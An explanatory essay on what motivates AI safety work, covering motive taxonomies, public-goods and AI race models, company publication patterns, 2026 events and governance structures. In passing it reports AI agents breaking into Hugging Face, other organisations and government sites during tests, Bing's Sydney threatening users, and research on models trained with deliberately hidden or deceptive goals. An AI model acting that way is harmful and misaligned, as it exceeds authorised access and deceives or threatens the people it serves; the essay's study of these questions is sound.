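# What Motivates AI Researchers and Developers to Do Safety and Public-Good Work

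## Kinds of motive and how to tell them apart

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It ranges from testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous chemical to tracing how a model's internal calculations produced an answer. Many of the people who do this work could earn more or gain more standing elsewhere, for instance in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. So could many of the programmers who build tools that anyone may use for free. Social scientists have long studied why people make such choices, mostly among charity donors and university scientists, and most of the concepts needed to understand AI researchers and developers come from that work.

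Incentives differ among the people who do this work. Founders and employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) often own equity, so their wealth rises with the success of the technology whose risks they study. Researchers in non-profits, universities and government institutes rarely have such a stake, but they need grants, jobs and publications. Volunteers who maintain shared software may receive only thanks.

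People disagree about who counts as a safety researcher. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This definition includes people who work on bias, privacy and misinformation, although many safety organisations reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The wider definition seems better for a study of motives, because someone who audits a hospital algorithm for racial bias and someone who studies whether a future system might escape human control may both be giving up money to protect strangers.

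### Gold, ribbons and puzzles

In *What motivates academic scientists to engage in research commercialization*, Alice Lam (2010) sorted scientists' reasons for patenting, licensing and founding companies into gold (money), ribbons (reputation and career) and puzzles (the satisfaction of the work itself). She interviewed 36 senior academics and surveyed about 735 scientists at five British research universities. Among those with links to industry, 83 per cent rated research funding an important or very important reason for those links, compared with 59 per cent for intellectual curiosity and 27 per cent for personal income.

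The figure for income is probably too low, as Lam suspected. Some of her interviewees laughed when money came up and mentioned school fees or the mortgage, and several said it was their wives who wanted the money. Safety researchers have even more reason than chemists to say that money doesn't motivate them.

Gold and ribbons are both extrinsic motivation, which means doing something for a separate reward or to avoid a penalty. Puzzles are intrinsic motivation, which means wanting or enjoying the activity itself. The scheme has no separate category for concern for others. Of the eight reasons on Lam's questionnaire, only one, providing placements or jobs for students, named other people who might benefit. Lam counted it under ribbons because such openings help a laboratory attract promising young researchers. In the interviews, however, one biomedical professor spoke of a possible drug for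 patients whom nothing else could treat, and a company founder spoke of a responsibility to the nation that paid for academic work. Lam put such remarks under "puzzle" because, she reasoned, these people acted on principle and without an outside reward.

*Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) applied her scheme to researchers who study AI in games. Personal interest averaged 4.7 out of 5 as a motive and commercialisation 1.93, though the survey drew only 27 replies and Cook calls the numbers anecdotal. He classed the wish to have an effect on the world under "ribbons". Two careful users of the scheme have now put that motive in different categories, so the scheme probably needs another one. Henry Sauermann, Wesley Cohen and Paula Stephan do list social impact among the motives that lead academics into commercial work, according to Lab Manager's *Why Academic Scientists Engage in Commercial Activities*.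 They also found virtually no association between an interest in money and patent applications.

The missing motive is usually called prosocial motivation, which means doing something because it benefits other people. Some psychologists treat it as a kind of intrinsic motivation, as Lam does. In AI work the two should be distinguished because they can lead to different choices. A researcher who works on safety because the problems are fascinating may move to capabilities research when the problems there become more interesting, while one who wants to protect people may put up with a dull year of checking test results.

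Lam also interviewed scientists who did what those around them expected. One joined a start-up partly because commercial work was part of his department's culture and a top academic had to have some. He was following a social norm, a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who don't. Another took company funding although he believed that universities and industry should stay distinct, and he kept joking that he was selling his soul. A third, a professor, saw commercial activity as part of his life. His motive was closer to identity, because he did the work out of a sense of who he was.

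In self-determination theory, which Lam draws on, these cases are points on one scale. People begin by obeying an outside rule. They may then partly internalize it, following it to fit in or feel worthy, and may eventually hold it as their own. An engineer might start running safety tests because her team expects it and, years later, feel that releasing an untested model would betray her own values. She would run the same tests throughout, and probably couldn't say when her reason changed.

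### Safety research as a public good

Concern for others matters so much in safety work because much safety research is a public good, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it. Self-interested actors therefore supply too little of it. For example, once someone publishes a way to detect a dangerous flaw in AI models, every developer can use it, and everyone the flaw might have harmed is better off.

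Suppose four companies can each spend 1 unit on safety research, and each unit spent returns 0.6 to every one of the four. The total return on a unit is 2.4, so the spending is worthwhile for the group, but the company that spends it gets back only 0.6 and loses 0.4. If all four spend, each ends 1.4 ahead. If only three spend, the fourth ends 1.8 ahead. Holding back is better by 0.4 whatever the others do, and if all four companies reason this way, they all end with zero.

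Now let the people who run one company count a unit of benefit to another company as worth *a* units to their own. Paying is then worth 0.6 + (3 × 0.6 × *a*), or 0.6 + 1.8*a*, and they pay once that is at least 1. The condition is *a* ≥ 0.4/1.8, or about 0.22. They need to care less than a quarter as much about the others as about themselves. (The example leaves out the fear of falling behind a rival, which is the business of race models.)

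The required weight shrinks as the benefit spreads. If the same unit returned 0.6 to each of 100 parties, *a* would need to be only about 0.007. However, *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that if altruism is the only motive, the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. The results differ because the four-company example assumes that a unit is worth the same however many others have contributed. In the standard model of altruism, each extra unit matters less, and a donor who cares only about the total is content to let someone else provide it. Since large charities do have many donors, Andreoni concluded that donors must have other motives too.

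### Warm glow

The standard account of why people give comes from Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), which suggested that social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a simple desire for a "warm glow" may move them. Warm glow is the satisfaction a person gets from the act of giving, apart from any satisfaction at the good it does. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* describes the resulting kinds of giver with utility functions, where *x* is what a person keeps, *g* is her own gift and *Y* is the total supply of the public good. A pure altruist has U(*x*, *Y*), so her own gift matters to her only because it adds to the total. Someone who gives only for the glow has U(*x*, *g*), and Andreoni calls these preferences "egoistic". An impure altruist has U(*x*, *g*, *Y*) and cares about both her own gift and the total.

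Pure altruism and warm glow, the satisfaction of having helped personally, lead to different reactions when someone else solves the problem. A purely altruistic safety researcher is delighted to hear that another team has solved hers, and she moves on to the next one. A researcher who works for the warm glow has lost something, because she wasn't the one who averted the harm. Most people would probably feel some of both.

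*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) reports an experiment that tested this difference. The researchers paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had burned, and let the student divide $40 or $46 between herself and books for the child. A foundation also gave a fixed sum, and no other donor was buying the child books. The researchers then compared choices in which the foundation gave $6 more and the student had $6 less. A pure altruist would cut her gift by the full $6, leaving both the child's books and her own remaining money unchanged. When the foundation's gift started at $4, students cut theirs by 97 cents for each dollar, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full dollar. When it started at $28, they cut theirs by 82 cents. Each additional book helps the child less, whoever pays for it, so the giver's own satisfaction makes up a larger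 part of the reason to give once the child has plenty.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used each student's six choices to estimate that 43.5 per cent were pure altruists, 38.8 per cent mixed altruism with warm glow, and 9 per cent gave only for the warm glow. The exact shares deserve little weight because six choices per person is thin evidence and the estimates depend on an assumed form of utility function. The students also weren't choosing careers, but if the pattern did carry over to that choice, warm glow would matter more in a well-staffed research field than in a neglected one.

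Altruism that brings a warm glow is selfish in one sense, but in that sense every deliberate act is. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ask whether concern for others can be a consistent preference, like a taste for one good over another. If it counts as a preference, even a saint pursues her own preferences, but this follows from how the word is used and is not evidence about her motives. For safety work, it matters more that the glow comes from feeling that one has helped, which is easier than actually helping.

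### Four tests

In the four-company example, the company's leaders may also get a warm glow from paying, *w*, and outside rewards, *r*, such as praise, easier recruitment or an avoided fine. They pay when 0.6 + 1.8*a* + *w* + *r* is at least 1. An *a* of about 0.22 is enough by itself, as is a fine of 0.4 for not paying, or a mixture such as *a* = 0.1, *w* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.12. An outsider who sees only that the company paid can't tell which of these was responsible. Lam's scientists are a real example of people doing the same thing with different motives. Among those who had founded or joined a company, about half were what she calls hybrids, committed both to science and to working with industry, nearly a third thought that academia and industry should stay distinct, and only a fifth held fully entrepreneurial views.

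We can therefore learn little about a person's motive from a single act. It helps to see what they do the next time, after one of the conditions has changed.

The simplest way to tell motives apart is to look at what a person gives up. A sacrifice can be a costly signal, an act that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would not make the sacrifice. A researcher who turns down valuable equity to work at a government institute shows that she wants something more than the equity, but it might be her friends' admiration or shorter hours rather than safety. Outsiders also rarely know how good the offer she refused was. Lower pay may also be the going rate for a job with an attractive mission (a purpose beyond profit), a trade-off that economists have modeled.

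Another test is whether the conduct continues when nobody is watching. Image motivation, the wish to be seen as a certain kind of person, depends on visibility, and Ariely, Bracha and Meier use this fact in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* to separate it from other motives. The students who bought books passed a fairly strict version of the test. They gave away $20.82 on average, about half of what they had, even though the experimenters knew their decisions only by claim-check numbers. But people may also do good in private for the sake of self-respect, which Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, count alongside reputation as a reward for good deeds. The test is also hard to apply to AI companies, because the best evidence is safety work that a company never publishes, which outsiders seldom see.

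Another way to tell motives apart is to watch what happens when rewards change. If a team drops its safety work as soon as the bonus for it ends, the bonus was its main motive. It is harder to interpret a case where people do less after a reward is introduced. Economists generally expect people to do more of what is rewarded, while many psychologists hold that rewards can weaken a person's own wish to act, an effect known as crowding out. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, reconcile the two views by noting that a reward carries information. A manager who offers extra pay for a task may reveal that the task is unpleasant. In their work on prosocial behaviour, they add that a reward casts doubt on the motive for a good deed. Someone who does less after a bonus is introduced may therefore have cared about the work, or about appearing to care. Nguyen, Lins and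 colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, propose that suitable rewards would make AI developers more willing to document and justify their decisions and that sanctions would make them less willing, but they had not yet run the experiment to test this.

The remaining test is whether the conviction came before the financial stake. It guards against motivated reasoning, in which people adopt a belief because it is convenient, without noticing that this is why. An engineer who decides that her employer's approach is the safe one a year after receiving its shares may be right and sincere, but the shares could also explain her belief. They could not if she had already argued the same thing as a student. In Lam's survey, the scientists with the most entrepreneurial values were also the most likely to call income important (59 per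 cent, against about 35 per cent of the other scientists doing commercial work). But Lam surveyed them only once, so the data can't establish whether the values led to the money or the money to the values.

An early belief in AI safety doesn't prove that a person's motive is disinterested. Many people came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. They may have held their views before they owned any equity, but the movement also supplied jobs and friends, which gave them other stakes in those views. A belief formed later can still be sincere, because some people learn that a technology is dangerous only by being paid to build it.

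### Motive and effect

Someone could pass all four tests and still do no good, because a bad project returns nothing however much its sponsors care. In the four-company example, a unit of research returns 2.4 whether the company paid out of concern, for the glow or to escape a fine, because *a*, *w* and *r* affect whether the company pays but not what the research achieves.

The definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend rightly has the same gap. A project counts as safety research because of its aim, which it may fail to achieve. That aim can also differ from the motive of the person working on the project, who may be there for the salary. A technique can also have effects other than the intended one. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less likely to produce hateful text, but it can also make the model more pleasant to use, which helps the company sell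 it and pay for a more powerful one. Whether such work makes the world safer on balance depends on AI systems and markets, so evidence of the researcher's sincerity can't settle it.

Knowing why a company funds safety research helps predict what it will do. A company that pays for the research to avoid a fine will stop when the fine is removed, and one that pays for good publicity will prefer research that impresses the public. Leaders who fund it because they care what happens to other people have a reason to check whether the research worked, and to drop it if it did not.

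## What profit, competition and regulation explain about company safety work

A company whose owners cared only about profit would still do some safety research, because they would want a product that works, customers and recruits who trust them, and as few lawsuits and fines as possible. Profit is a strong explanation for companies' safety work because it assumes nothing about anyone's sincerity and because much safety research is profitable.

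### Safety that sells

Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, began as a safety technique, but a company hoping to sell a chatbot would have wanted the more helpful model anyway. Other safety work has a less obvious market. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe the difference in terms of a "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up by making a system safe. In their model, the safety *s* of a system is

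*s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ)

where *X* is the computing power spent on safety, *p* is the system's performance, and *A* and α determine how much safety the spending buys. If θ is large, each gain in performance makes safety harder to achieve, and the tax is high. If θ is zero or negative, there is little or no tax. Jensen and his co-authors give self-driving cars as an example, since hardly anyone will buy one that isn't safe.

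In most industries, reputation, courts and regulators also push companies to make their products safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can avoid unsafe products only if they can recognise them, and even engineers struggle to predict how a neural network will fail. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a bigger one costs its owners no more. Much of the harm might fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators usually know less than the companies do, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

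Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. According to Askell and two colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. This explanation doesn't depend on drug companies having better motives than AI developers. Askell and colleagues treated companies as pure profit-seekers to analyse a worst case, but said they didn't believe this and warned that treating companies this way can help to make it true.

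### What the companies published

If commercial incentives drive safety research, companies should mostly do the kinds that help their business. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) seem to have been the first to examine this systematically, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one category. They then considered how work in each category might improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

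Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal calculations into concepts people understand, accounted for 24 per cent. Robustness, meaning reliable behaviour on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, made up 13 per cent, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities and tendencies made up 11 per cent. No other category made up more than 4 per cent.

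Most of this fits the commercial explanation. Training on human feedback makes a better chatbot. Robustness research helps a company avoid embarrassments like Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users under the alter ego Sydney. Governments had begun to require safety evaluations, and a company that develops its own can influence what regulators come to expect. Delaney and colleagues point out that the company can also make the tests too easy, so these incentives don't always encourage good safety research.

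They expected companies to keep neglecting three kinds of work. They found no papers on multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when AI systems interact. If two companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to know which company to blame. They found two papers on "safety by design", which looks for new ways of building AI that come with stronger guarantees, perhaps mathematical proofs. This work would take years to produce benefits, if it ever did. They found one paper on "model organisms of misalignment", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it. A company that builds one may alarm the public, encourage new regulation and create evidence for a later negligence suit.

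Anthropic continued to build models with deliberate flaws for researchers to study. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged teams of researchers to discover it. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work because it had pioneered the approach. Anthropic also produced most of the interpretability papers they reviewed. Customers rarely notice interpretability work, though it impresses potential recruits, and Delaney and colleagues wondered whether Anthropic's values and history explained the work better than general commercial incentives did.

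A count of papers is only a rough guide to what companies do. It leaves out unpublished research, which may be common in robustness because publication can help attackers, and it doesn't show how much money each kind of work received. The judgements about incentives were also qualitative, and one can find some commercial benefit in almost any research. In a footnote, Delaney and colleagues add that the values of staff or leaders may lead companies to do more safety research than their incentives suggest, and that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for all three companies when they began. They left values out of the analysis because it was unclear which kinds of research they would favour, and because companies may care more about profit as more money is at stake.

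### How a race erodes precautions

A company also has a commercial reason to skip safety work, because doing so might help it beat its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

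A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all *n* teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, since its own win yields *s* on average and a rival's yields *s*(1 − *e*), so the cut gains it ε*se*/µ. But the team might have won without the cut, with probability 1/*n*, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it ε/*n*. Cutting pays until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). (If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.)

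With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2 if there are two teams and *s* = 1/5 if there are five, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent with five.

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all capabilities are known, the leading team can set its precautions according to its lead over the runner-up, ∆. To overtake a leader with precautions *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own precautions to just below *s* − ∆. Winning would then be worth about *s* − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it holds back only if *s* is no more than ∆/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = ∆/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and takes few precautions when its lead is small. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the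 formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, a 33 per cent risk when each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk when each knows its own and the other's.

Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

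A founder may have high enmity (*e*) for unselfish reasons, for example because she is convinced that her rivals would misuse the technology. In this model, she cuts precautions exactly as a profit-seeker with the same *e* would.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simulated race. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development (one step forward) and unsafe development (one and a half steps and a higher payoff). Unsafe choices added to a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants,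 people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher in the two fullest models. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain, as it was statistically significant in only one of those models. Participants also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how readily people impose a risk on strangers.

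### When holding back pays

A company that expects its rivals to be careful may find it profitable to be careful too. Askell and colleagues set out the condition. Let *p* be the probability, in the company's opinion, that its rival will develop responsibly. The company gets *a* if both do, *b* if only it does, *c* if only the rival does and *d* if neither does. Being responsible is rational when

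*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five changes therefore make a company more likely to be careful: more trust in its rival (a higher *p*), more to gain from mutual care (a higher *a*), less to lose by being careful alone (a higher *b*), less to gain by exploiting a careful rival (a lower *c*), and a worse outcome if everyone is careless (a lower *d*). Suppose *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Cutting corners is then better whatever the rival does. If customers leave a company that is less careful than its rival, so that *c* falls to 2, being careful is better when the company is more than 50 per cent sure that the rival will be careful. If the companies also realise that a careless race would be worse than they had thought, and *d* falls to 0.5, that threshold falls to one third.

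Sincerity can be useful even among profit-seekers if others believe in it. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. Such a promise can slow a race only if rivals trust it. Askell and colleagues note that self-regulation among American nuclear operators has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions.

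*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careless developers move *s* times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability *r*. If all are careless, they reach the prize sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*, so developers as a group do better by being careful when (1 − *r*)*s* is below 1. Each developer has a stronger incentive to be careless, because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half. Care therefore prevails in the simulated population only when (1 − *r*) × 3*s* is below 1. At *s* = 1.5, developers would be better off careful once the risk passes 33 per cent, but they don't become careful until it passes 78 per cent.

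Between those two figures, careful developers can help by slowing careless ones down, for instance by reporting them or refusing to share knowledge. Han and colleagues find that this usually works better than helping other careful developers go faster. Below 33 per cent, however, strong penalties suppress fast work that would have benefited the developers, while rewards do not. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may be stronger once it is clearly high. But a disaster in this model hurts only the developer who causes it. If it also hurts people who had no share in the prize, there is a case for penalties at a much lower risk.

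*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-maximising firms that watch each other for years and can change speed at any time, which neither Armstrong's model nor Askell's simple example covers. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more capable AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Capability raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when the firms race together than when they keep pace with safety together. Both firms prefer to keep pace together if the danger, expressed as a constant hazard rate, is greater than this difference in growth.

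Even if both firms prefer mutual restraint, each might still do better by breaking it. When the hazard is low, they race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard is high enough, only restraint is stable, even without government intervention.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict what Armstrong and colleagues found about knowledge, probably because they model a race that happens only once. In that race, knowing a rival's position helps a team decide how far to cut its precautions. In a continuing race, it also lets a firm respond when the rival speeds up.

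*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing might add to the risk of catastrophe. It considers three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they follow the common rule that best serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

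These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75 per cent is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of competition at whatever level would make this rational, rather than measuring it in real companies. The model would therefore count anything else that hurries a company as competition, such as its leaders' belief that they must get there before someone worse does.

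### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

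The new position is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived for a leader that knows how far behind its rivals are, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. A self-interested explanation is that the promise required little sacrifice while it was unlikely to apply, and Anthropic gave it up as its models became more powerful. A mission-based explanation is that the company had realised that stopping alone would achieve little, as Gan also finds. A company that believed this should want a rule for everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rivals supported him. They also cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

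Self-interest seems a somewhat better explanation here. The argument against one company stopping alone was already familiar when Anthropic made the promise, and the biggest change since then was how much Anthropic stood to lose by keeping it.

At about the same time, Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models and lost government contracts as a result. It objected to mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was incompatible with democratic values, and to fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current AI was too unreliable. Its app then went to the top of the download charts. A company thinking only of revenue would more likely have signed, because it could predict losing the contracts but could not count on gaining the downloads. Still, the refusal was arguably good advertising, and it probably also pleased employees whom the company could not easily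 replace.

The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence of a motive beyond short-term profit, though a rather specific one. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the military for other purposes. Its leaders gave up money over surveillance and weapons, but we can't infer from that how much they would give up to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)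 that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more of its training after its agents probed government sites. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

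Sincere concern would explain these pauses, and so would self-interest. Pausing sets a company back in a race, but few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers, and further break-ins would risk lawsuits and new laws. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms that care only about profit hold back once the danger is high enough, so such a company might pause because it learned that the danger was greater than it had thought. Hugging Face had also disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI paused. A pause would be much better evidence of concern for outsiders if they hadn't known about the accident.

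In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but carries no penalty for breaking it. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the AI race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

### Legal ties to a mission

Some companies have adopted legal forms meant to stop their leaders from putting profit first. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of an ordinary corporation answer mainly to its stockholders, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter.

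In practice this lets directors sacrifice some profit but does little to make them do so. The law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. Only stockholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares (or $2 million worth in a listed company, if that is less) can sue over how directors balance them, so a member of the public whom the company endangers can't bring such a suit. Stockholders can also vote to abandon the form, and CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had quietly done so the year before.

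Anthropic has created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. In 2025, for example, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. However, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust also didn't prevent the company from dropping its pause pledge. The trustees may have agreed with the change, since people with a duty to a mission can disagree about what it requires.

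At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. It will have more to give away if the company prospers, so it has a financial reason not to slow the company down. Under an earlier version of this arrangement, the non-profit's legal control was not enough to make its decision last. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but took him back within days, after investors objected and most of the staff, on whom much of the company's value depended, threatened to leave.

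### What is left over

Incentives explain fairly well why all the leading companies do some safety research, why so much of it improves their products, and why none wants to slow down alone. They explain less well why companies with similar customers, laws and rivals behave differently. Anthropic's heavy investment in interpretability, its work on models deliberately trained to deceive, and its refusal of the military's terms look more like the choices of particular people than a response to the market.

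Outsiders who respond to such differences by helping the company with the better motives may make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. They find that giving such a developer cheaper computing power typically makes a disaster less likely if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes one more likely if it is only somewhat more so.

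Some of the incentives also depend on other people's motives. Reputation gives companies a commercial reason to do safety work only because some customers and recruits care about safety. A profit-seeking company may fund safety research to attract good researchers, but this works only if enough of them choose jobs partly because they want to do that research or work for a company that does.

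## How a mission can take the place of pay

Some people will accept lower pay to work for a cause they believe in. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a worker gives up for a job's other attractions, or the extra pay a worker demands for its drawbacks. In AI safety, the size of this differential would help show how much researchers care about the work and how easily a richer employer could hire them away.

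Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled workers who believe in their organisation's purpose. They had schools, hospitals, charities and public agencies in mind, but note that a profit-making company can have a mission too.

### What belief in the mission is worth

A worker takes on a project that either succeeds or fails. Her effort, *e*, is the probability that it succeeds, and it costs her *e*²/2, so each additional bit of effort is harder than the last. Her employer can't observe her effort but can pay her a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. If she believes in the mission, success is also worth *t* to her, quite apart from the money. She chooses the effort that makes *e*(*b* + *t*) − *e*²/2 as large as possible, which is

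*e* = *b* + *t*

Belief in the mission raises an employee's effort by the same amount as a bonus of equal value, and it costs her employer nothing.

Suppose the employer gains 1 from success. It keeps 1 − *b* of that, so it can expect (1 − *b*)(*b* + *t*). (It also pays a fixed wage, but it sets this as low as it can, and the example leaves it out.) If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the employer does best with

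*b* = (1 − *t*)/2

For a worker who doesn't care about the mission, *t* is 0, the bonus is 0.5 and her effort is 0.5. If *t* is 0.4, the bonus falls to 0.3 and her effort rises to 0.7. The committed worker succeeds more often but earns less on average (0.21 against 0.25). A worker who valued success at least as much as her employer did would get no bonus.

The worker who cares about the mission can benefit from this arrangement. Counting the value she places on success and subtracting her effort, she ends with 0.245, while the worker who doesn't care ends with 0.125. Her employer gains more from her conviction than she does, though, because its expected return rises from 0.25 to 0.49.

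These figures change when she has a good offer from an employer with no mission, as many AI researchers do. If that offer is worth 0.32 to her, her current employer has to pay enough to match it. The bonus is then 0.8 for a worker with no interest in the mission and 0.4 for one whose *t* is 0.4. Both put in an effort of 0.8, so the mission now lowers pay by its full value but doesn't increase effort. If the outside offer improves to 0.5, the committed worker's bonus has to rise to 0.6.

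Besley and Ghatak find signs of this in American hospitals. Non-profit hospitals used performance bonuses for their managers less than for-profit hospitals did. But as managed care increased competition, non-profits tied their top managers' pay more closely to financial results. An employer with a mission can pay less than the market rate, but it still has to respond to competition. If two employers want the same researcher and their missions appeal to her equally, neither can use its mission to pay her less.

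### Who goes where

Sorting means that people with different motives end up in different jobs or organisations. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see what motivates each worker, which is optimistic. But in the example without outside offers, pay partly sorts workers even if employers can't see their motives. A worker who cares only about money and takes the committed worker's contract, with its bonus of 0.3, will make an effort of 0.3 and get a payoff of 0.045. He would get 0.125 from an ordinary company, so he has no reason to pretend to be committed.

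A mission motivates a researcher more when she shares it. Suppose she values success at 0.4 in an organisation whose aims she shares and at 0.1 in one whose aims she only tolerates. In the second, she needs a larger bonus, 0.45, and still makes less effort, 0.55, although she is equally able. One safety researcher may want a careful company to build powerful AI first, while another thinks nobody should build it yet. Both may be devoted to safety, yet each might work half-heartedly for the other's employer. An employer can adjust its mission towards what its staff want, which raises their effort and reduces the bonus they need, but this works less well than hiring people who already agree with the mission.

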